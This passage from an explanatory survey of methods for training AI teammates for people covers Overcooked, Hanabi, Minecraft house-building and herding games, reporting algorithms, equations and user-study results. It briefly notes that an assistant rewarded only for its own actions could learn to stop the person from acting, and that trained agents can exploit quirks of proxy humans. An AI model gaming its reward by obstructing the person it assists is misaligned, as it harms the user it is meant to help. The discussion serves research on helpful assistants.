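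A clone trained on a few games uses much of its data to learn basics such as putting onions in pots. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, proposed teaching these basics first. They trained a network by self-play until it was close to optimal, then used its weights as the starting point for cloning people. A network with random weights starts by predicting nearly random behaviour, but most people are closer to optimal than to random. Starting near optimal therefore lets the human data go towards learning how people fall short of optimal play. Shah and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they started their model of human planning from near-optimal behaviour.

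The researchers tested this on kitchens that the clones had not seen. They had one simulated game from each of 40 kitchens and used half of the games for training. The clones received a full description of the kitchen as 910 numbers, because it is hard to design features by hand that suit every kitchen. The clone that started from random weights never served a soup in any of the five test kitchens, while the one that started from the self-play weights completed the task and scored much closer to the simulated person.

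Yet the two clones predicted the person's actions almost equally well. The game moves quickly, and the simulated person waited in about 55% of steps. A model can score well on prediction by giving waiting a high probability, even if it predicts poorly what the person will do when they move. As with the models of bandit choice in earlier sections, a designer has to run the model forward to see this failure.

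An AI trained as a best response to the poor clone did worse with the simulated person than one trained by self-play, which uses no human model. An AI trained as a best response to the improved clone scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. Yang and colleagues did not test any of this with real people. Their simulated person also suited the method, because it differed from an optimal player mainly in being slow.

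A realistic human model may still be a poor training partner. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares models of human drivers and of people handing over objects, and distinguishes how humanlike a model's behaviour is from how useful the model is for training a robot.

### Combining imitation with search

Clones of skilled players tend to be weaker than the players themselves. The players plan ahead, while a clone only reacts to the current position. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added planning but kept it close to human habits. Their method, piKL, gives each action a probability

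P(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where π(a) is the probability from the clone and Q(a) is the value that a search estimates by simulating what might happen next. This is the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1/λ, except that each option also counts in proportion to how often people choose it.

Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, but the search finds that B is worth one point more. The probability of B rises to 45% with λ = 5 and to 64% with λ = 1. A move that people make once in a thousand times would stay below 1% even if it were also worth one point more than A. The model therefore plays better than the clone without using strategies that no person would use.

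In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search that has nearly the same effect. For chess players rated around 1900, the clone alone predicted 53.2% of moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. For weaker players, rated around 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. Letting the search depart too far from the clone made predictions worse than using no search. With some settings, the clone with search predicted people's moves better than the clone alone and won more than 90% of its games against the clone.

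In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL to train partners for Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A model trained to imitate the play in about 240,000 online games averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. Models improved by piKL averaged 21.8 to 22.7 depending on λ, which let the researchers represent partners with different levels of skill.

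They also changed how the AI learned its best response. Reinforcement learning can find odd moves that happen to make a clone play better but would only confuse a person. The clone has seen few such moves, so its reactions to them are unreliable. To discourage them, the AI picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ ln π(a), with λ = 0.1.

If people make one move half the time and another 1% of the time, the AI prefers the rare move only if its expected score is at least 0.39 points higher. During real games, the AI also ran a search before each move to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

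The tests with people were encouraging but not conclusive. In the first, 56 players of mixed ability each played with the piKL-based AI, with an AI that played a plain best response to the clone, and with a human expert they did not know. The average scores were 17.2, 16.7 and 14.5 respectively. The difference between the two AIs was not significant, and with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, even their lead over the human experts is uncertain. In the second, experts played over 100 games with each AI. They averaged 22.2 points with the piKL-based AI and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097), and had perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058).

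Tests like these are expensive and hard to repeat, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxy humans for Hanabi that any researcher can use for testing. They trained the proxies to imitate human play in more than 147,000 games, then improved them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Researchers can use the proxies online but cannot download them, which makes it harder to train an AI to exploit their quirks. The team released only 3,079 games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

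Clones may not capture everything about how people play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found that clones of human Hanabi players kept the conventions that people share but lost behaviour that distinguishes people from AI players. For example, the clones played cards that nobody had hinted at, but not in the same situations as people. The study tested plain clones trained on up to about 18,000 games, not the larger, improved proxies. Still, an AI teammate could score well with a proxy and have problems that appear only with real players.

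The policy that keeps an AI close to human play can also be built without recorded games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a written description of human Hanabi conventions, had it write a program that followed them, and used that program to guide self-play. The resulting AI got the best scores yet with the proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built.

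### Helping someone build an unknown house

*AssistanceZero* extends this approach to an assistant that, unlike the AI in Overcooked and Hanabi, does not know what the team is trying to achieve. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or filled with one of nine types of block. The team gains a point for each action that brings the grid closer to the plan and loses a point for each action that takes it further away. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but real houses have regularities, such as flat floors and matching walls, that the assistant can learn.

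The researchers first trained the assistant by proximal policy optimization, the policy-gradient method that Chan and colleagues used for their bandit robots, but this failed almost completely. The assistant shares its reward with the person, so it earns points for blocks the person places and can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Its early guesses are also usually wrong. If the assistant places a block correctly with probability p, and a misplaced block has to be removed, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. The assistant therefore learns early in training to build nothing, so it never discovers how to help.

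Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and giving it extra training on placing the right type of block, helped a little. However, according to the paper, an assistant with this reward could gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates inferring what the person wants from choosing the assistant's actions. A network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how much reward will follow. A tree search then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. At each step, it picks an action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want.

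Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that the plan has a plank at some location and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing a plank there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of a plank were 40%, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the search would favour a safer action, such as digging out a foundation whose outline the person has already marked. The network learns to predict the house and the person directly from completed training games, where the right answers are known, so these predictions don't depend on the noisy reward.

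The next table shows the average results with a simulated person cloned from human play, on houses the assistants had not seen in training. The person's actions are placing and breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic policy-gradient training | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best policy-gradient version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
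| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. Switching off the search after training did not change these results, so the search helped mainly by giving the network better actions to learn from. In a separate test, a version of the assistant without a memory of the game built nothing useful.

### Which human model trains the best assistant

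The researchers then compared eight models of human play. Two used no human data and learned to build well. The other six drew on only 18 recorded building sessions by five people, who worked alone in half of them and in the other half had help from an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. Three of these models were clones, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The other three each added piKL search to one of the clones. The table shows the two models without human data and the two based on all 18 sessions. The second column gives the typical probability that each model assigned to what people did when building alone, converted from the paper's average losses.

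| Human model | Probability given to people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient builder | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| Tree-search builder | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with piKL | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The policy-gradient builder, which roughly models a noisily optimal person, was by far the worst at predicting people. The clone predicted them best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated over a long session. Adding piKL brought its speed close to that of real people with little loss of accuracy. The speeds match partly because the researchers considered human building speed when they chose how closely the search should follow the clone.

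A clone trained on sessions of people building both alone and with a helper predicted what people did with help better than a clone trained only on people building alone. Recording a few assisted sessions is therefore an easy way to make the human model more reliable in the situations where the AI will use it.

The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two models that used no human data did worst. For the final assistant, they chose the piKL model trained on all the sessions. With that model as the simulated person, this assistant cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced human helper cut them only to 241.

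Sixteen people then tried the final assistant. Each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human. The researchers varied the order of the four conditions because people build a house faster when they have built it before. They did not tell participants which assistant they had.

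People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone (one-sided p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

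This is good evidence that a model built from 18 recorded sessions can train an assistant that helps real people, at least in one game and with a small sample. But the participants could see the plan throughout, as could the simulated person in training, so a correction always meant that the assistant had misread the plan. Someone designing their own house might remove a wall because they had just realised they disliked it, and the assistant was never trained with a person who changes their mind.

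## Training with varied artificial partners and adapting during play

Training a teammate with a human model requires recordings of people doing the task, and a model cloned from a few players covers only some of the ways people play. Researchers can instead train the AI without a human model, using many artificial partners that differ in skill and style, hoping that it will cope with a real person as it would with any other unfamiliar partner.

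### From one partner to a population

DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced the best-known version, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It has three steps:

1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save copies of each agent at several stages of its training.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing its partner from among them in each game.

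In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used eight agents and three copies of each, for a total of 24 partners in an Overcooked kitchen. Agents that start training from different points can develop different habits, and the copies from early in training stand in for beginners.

The new agent learns the behaviour that scores highest on average across its partners. Suppose half of the partners pass onions over a counter and half carry them round it. An agent that always waits at the counter scores 200 with the first group and 20 with the second, an average of 110. An agent that does all the cooking itself scores 120 with everyone. An agent that watches its partner for a few seconds, then picks the better approach, might average 150. Training with varied partners therefore rewards the agent for recognising them, provided it can remember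 what they have done. Unlike the worst-case training discussed for bandits, averaging lets good results with some partners make up for bad results with others.

Later methods make the partners differ on purpose. Maximum entropy population training rewards partners for acting unlike one another. CoMeDi favours partners that score badly when paired with each other, since this suggests they follow different conventions.

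### Generating new partners

Even a varied population contains few styles compared with people. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on 100,000 games between members of a population. The first network, the encoder, summarises a player's style in a game as 16 numbers, z. The second, the decoder, predicts the player's next action, aₜ, from z and the game so far. Training maximizes

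Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's summaries, q, close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution usually produces a plausible player. Each training game uses a newly drawn z, and some of the resulting partners have styles between those of two members of the population.

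A little human data can steer this generator. The researchers encode the human games as summaries, average these, and draw new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. They also use the games to adjust the generator's weights. They had 15 human games for one kitchen and 38 shorter ones for the other. As in Yang and colleagues' method, the basics of cooking did not have to come from the human games.

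Eighty people then played 60-second games with nine agents in two kitchens. One was the standard Counter Circuit. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average team scores when each source of partners was used directly and when it was used through a generator.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generator | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generator |
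|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy population and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The agent trained with the steered generator scored highest in both kitchens. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods, but the leads calculated from the scores are about 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead was not significant (p = 0.43).

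The "direct" entry for human recordings is an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human model. It beat all three populations in the harder kitchen, but two of them beat it in Counter Circuit. Strouse and colleagues had found that a population could do better than a clone, so which one does better seems to depend on the kitchen and the population.

A generator also can't produce strategies that are missing from its training games. For example, CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, because the method avoids combinations of partners that can ruin a game, as mixing onion and tomato strategies can. Agents trained with these partners did badly in Multi-strategy Counter with or without the generator.

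### Working out the partner's type during play

An agent trained with many partners may settle on one compromise that works tolerably with all of them. To avoid this, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, had the agent keep an explicit estimate of its partner's type:

1. They recorded games between artificial partners and trained an autoencoder to summarise a stretch of play and predict the player's next few actions.
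2. They grouped similar summaries into clusters, each representing one type of partner. A measure of how well separated the clusters were determined how many to use.
3. They trained one agent with partners generated from each cluster and told it which cluster its partner came from. For each type, the agent learned a set of adjustments that made some of its actions more likely and others less likely.
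4. With a new partner, the agent gives every type a weight, updates the weights after each action, and plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

The update in the last step is called fixed share. If type c gave the partner's actual action a probability of p_c, its loss is −log p_c. The agent first computes

w_c ← w_c × exp(−η × loss_c)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then shares a small part of the total equally among the K types:

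w_c ← (1 − α)w_c + α/K.

With η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step limits how certain the agent can become, so that it can still adapt when the person changes. Suppose one type mostly fills pots and the other mostly serves, each choosing its typical action with probability 0.8 and the other type's with probability 0.2. After ten pot-filling actions, Bayes' rule alone favours the first type by about a million to one. If the person then switches to serving, the second type takes the lead only after 11 serving actions. With α = 0.05, the first type's weight never rises above about 97%, and the second type takes the lead after three serving actions.

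The method comes with a guarantee about regret, here the gap between the agent's total prediction loss and that of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight. If the best sequence contains m stretches with the same type, this gap grows no faster than

√(T(m ln K + m ln(T/m)))

over T steps, apart from a constant factor. The guarantee covers predictions of the partner's actions and does not limit how many soups the team loses. If a person resembles none of the types, the response to the closest one may still be poor.

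In a test with artificial partners, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of the agent without the sharing step did not adjust to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

They then recruited 119 people, each of whom played three four-minute games: one with this new agent, one with an agent trained with Liang and colleagues' kind of generator, and one with an agent trained directly with the population. The new agent scored significantly higher than both others. The choice of partner accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in score between the same person's games (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also trusted the new agent more than the one trained directly with the population, and rated their teamwork with it as more fluent.

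The method was weaker in a kitchen where neither cook could serve a soup alone. When tested there with artificial partners, the agent trained directly with a population of partners outscored the one trained with generated partners in all three comparisons, in one case by 78.5 to 56.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator produced too many unhelpful partners, and that the agent earned too little reward with them to learn the task.

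A type learned in one kitchen may also be of little use in a different activity. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what a partner can do, such as carry a bulky object, and reuse the estimate in later tasks. Their method simulates joint plans under different sets of abilities and compares them with what happened, so it needs no population of partners. On 225 recorded Overcooked games played by 15 people, the estimates were much better when the method used several plausible plans for each set of abilities instead of one. The analysis used finished games, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have improved the teamwork.

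### Blocking states and changing kitchens

Partners trained from different random starts may still play in similar ways. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, force differences by penalising partners for coming close to chosen states of the game:

new reward = reward − α Σ 1/(distance to blocked state + ε), summed over the blocked states.

A partner penalised for using the shortest route to the pot, for example, has to learn a detour. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. It receives the normal reward but no information about which states are blocked. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up an ingredient, would make the partner useless, so the method gradually shifts towards states that can be blocked with little loss of reward.

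In a game where four agents must each reach a different destination, there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Agents trained with state blocking scored 957 with partners from separate training runs, compared with 236 for the next-best method. Most methods scored over 940 when agents played with copies of themselves, so the difficulty was in playing with partners that had learned a different convention for who goes where.

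Forty people then played 60-second games in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. The comparison methods included plain self-play, fictitious co-play and Liang and colleagues' generator. State blocking gave the highest average score in every kitchen (p < 0.001). It also led to the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork (p < 0.01 for both).

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained a population of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population in equally varied kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game.

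Seventy-three people each played a 200-step game with the new agent and with each of five others, which were trained using different methods: fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner, and self-play across varied kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five in the two kitchens tested, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The first four of the other agents had trained in those two kitchens, while the new agent had not.

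The varied kitchens and the training in prediction are more likely explanations for this result than greater variety among the partners. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, this population scored 0.30, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi's.

Training with varied partners may also not be enough when good teamwork is hard to discover. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) train their population of partners with an extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. They then reward the main agent for moving play towards the style of better teams. Suppose current play looks 30% like a team rated 0.9 and 70% like one rated 0.4, for an expected quality of 0.55. If the percentages reverse a few steps later, expected quality rises to 0.75, and the agent gets a bonus proportional to the increase of 0.20.

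They tested this agent with 30 people. Ten each played with one AI, and 20 played in pairs with an AI as the third player. The agent scored significantly higher than both a maximum entropy agent and a generator-trained agent in two of six settings. It scored 251 against 217 and 174 in the two-player game with a long chain of steps, and 479 against 435 and 423 in a three-player game where teammates depended on each other for supplies. With only ten teams of each size, smaller differences in the other four settings could easily have gone undetected.

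### Do agents trained on variety learn to predict their partner?

The agent that Patrick Zhang and colleagues trained distinguishes between kinds of partner, rather than just playing a safe compromise that works with all of them. A simple classifier could identify from the internal state of the agent's network whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. When the same classifier labelled real people, those labelled "late" reported the most experience of Overcooked, although the relationship was loose.

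The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion, and the nearer pot needed two more onions while the farther pot needed only one. It tended to use the nearer pot when a well-trained partner could add the last onion, but with a poorly trained partner it tended to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

Variety alone may not explain the prediction, because the researchers also trained the agent to predict the next state, which includes the partner's position. The comparison agent's internal state did not reveal the partner's skill in the same way, but that agent lacked both the prediction training and the varied partners. Testing an agent with varied partners but no prediction training would separate the two explanations. Liang and colleagues' agents had no prediction training, and one participant noticed that an agent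 started putting onions on the counter after the participant had done so. This suggests some adaptation, but it is only an anecdote.

Predicting the partner's actions seems to help. In Counter Circuit, removing this prediction from the state-blocking method lowered its average score with unfamiliar AI partners from 168 to 142, though results varied by about 30 points between training runs.

Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with people, which they describe in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. A language model, GPT-4o, writes two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if the rules predict that the person will deliver a finished soup, the agent can fetch onions for the next one. GPT-4o revises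 the rules after practice games with an artificial partner, and the finished rules run as ordinary code.

Twenty volunteers played with this agent and with two reduced versions. One wrote the prediction rules but did not use their output to choose actions, and the other had no prediction rules. The full agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, the version that did not use its predictions came second, and the version without prediction rules came last. Most of the full agent's leads were significant.

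With AI partners, by contrast, the full agent scored an average of 154 over all kitchens and positions, the version that ignored its predictions 155, and the version without prediction 145. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting on predictions is less reliable when an AI partner's behaviour is hard to interpret. The prediction rules are much like a hand-written human model, but a language model wrote them. The agent therefore needs no human recordings, though it still relies on assumptions about what a partner will do.

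### Comparing the two recipes

In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, Bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a herding game for a small comparison between training with a human model and self-play. Each of 62 people worked with one of three AI teammates to drive three to five cattle into a pen. The teammates all moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose which animal to herd next. One followed a rule derived from human play, one had trained by self-play, and the "human-sensitive" one had trained with the rule-following agent.

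The researchers measured how closely each player's choices and paths matched those of human pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For paths, the rule-following agent scored 0.069 higher than the human-sensitive agent and 0.118 higher than the self-play agent, which is unsurprising because its rule came from human play.

Participants behaved much the same whichever teammate they had, with no significant overall difference in their choices (p = 0.18) or paths (p = 0.37). In trials with five animals, however, they made more typical choices beside the rule-following agent than beside the human-sensitive one. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences. Its measures also assess how humanlike the play was, so they don't show which team herded best.

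A human model needs recordings of people playing, though piKL can make better use of a small set. Training with varied partners instead requires a fast simulator, a lot of computing and a population of partners that includes the strategies people will use. Patrick Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for three billion steps, compared with 30 million for state blocking.

Two of the studies had real people play with both agents trained with varied partners and agents trained with a human model. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people scored higher with fictitious co-play than with an agent trained with a cloned human model. In Liang and colleagues' study, the basic version of each method won in one kitchen, and the combination scored highest in both. Liang and colleagues used a plain clone as their human model, so an agent trained with a stronger one might have done better. The Overcooked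 studies from 2025 and 2026 did not have people play with an agent trained on human recordings, so they show that varied training has improved, but not that it now works better than training with a human model.

Tests with a proxy human cannot establish how well an agent performs with people. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a clone can exploit the habits of a similar clone, so its score with a proxy may be a poor predictor of its score with people.

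Both methods also leave out most of how people learn. In Liang and colleagues' study, about half of the participants called themselves Overcooked novices, and participants' scores rose as they played more games. The saved copies used in fictitious co-play differ in skill, but each copy's skill stays the same throughout a game. The fixed-share method can follow someone who moves from one known type to another, but its training does not reward the agent for helping that person improve.
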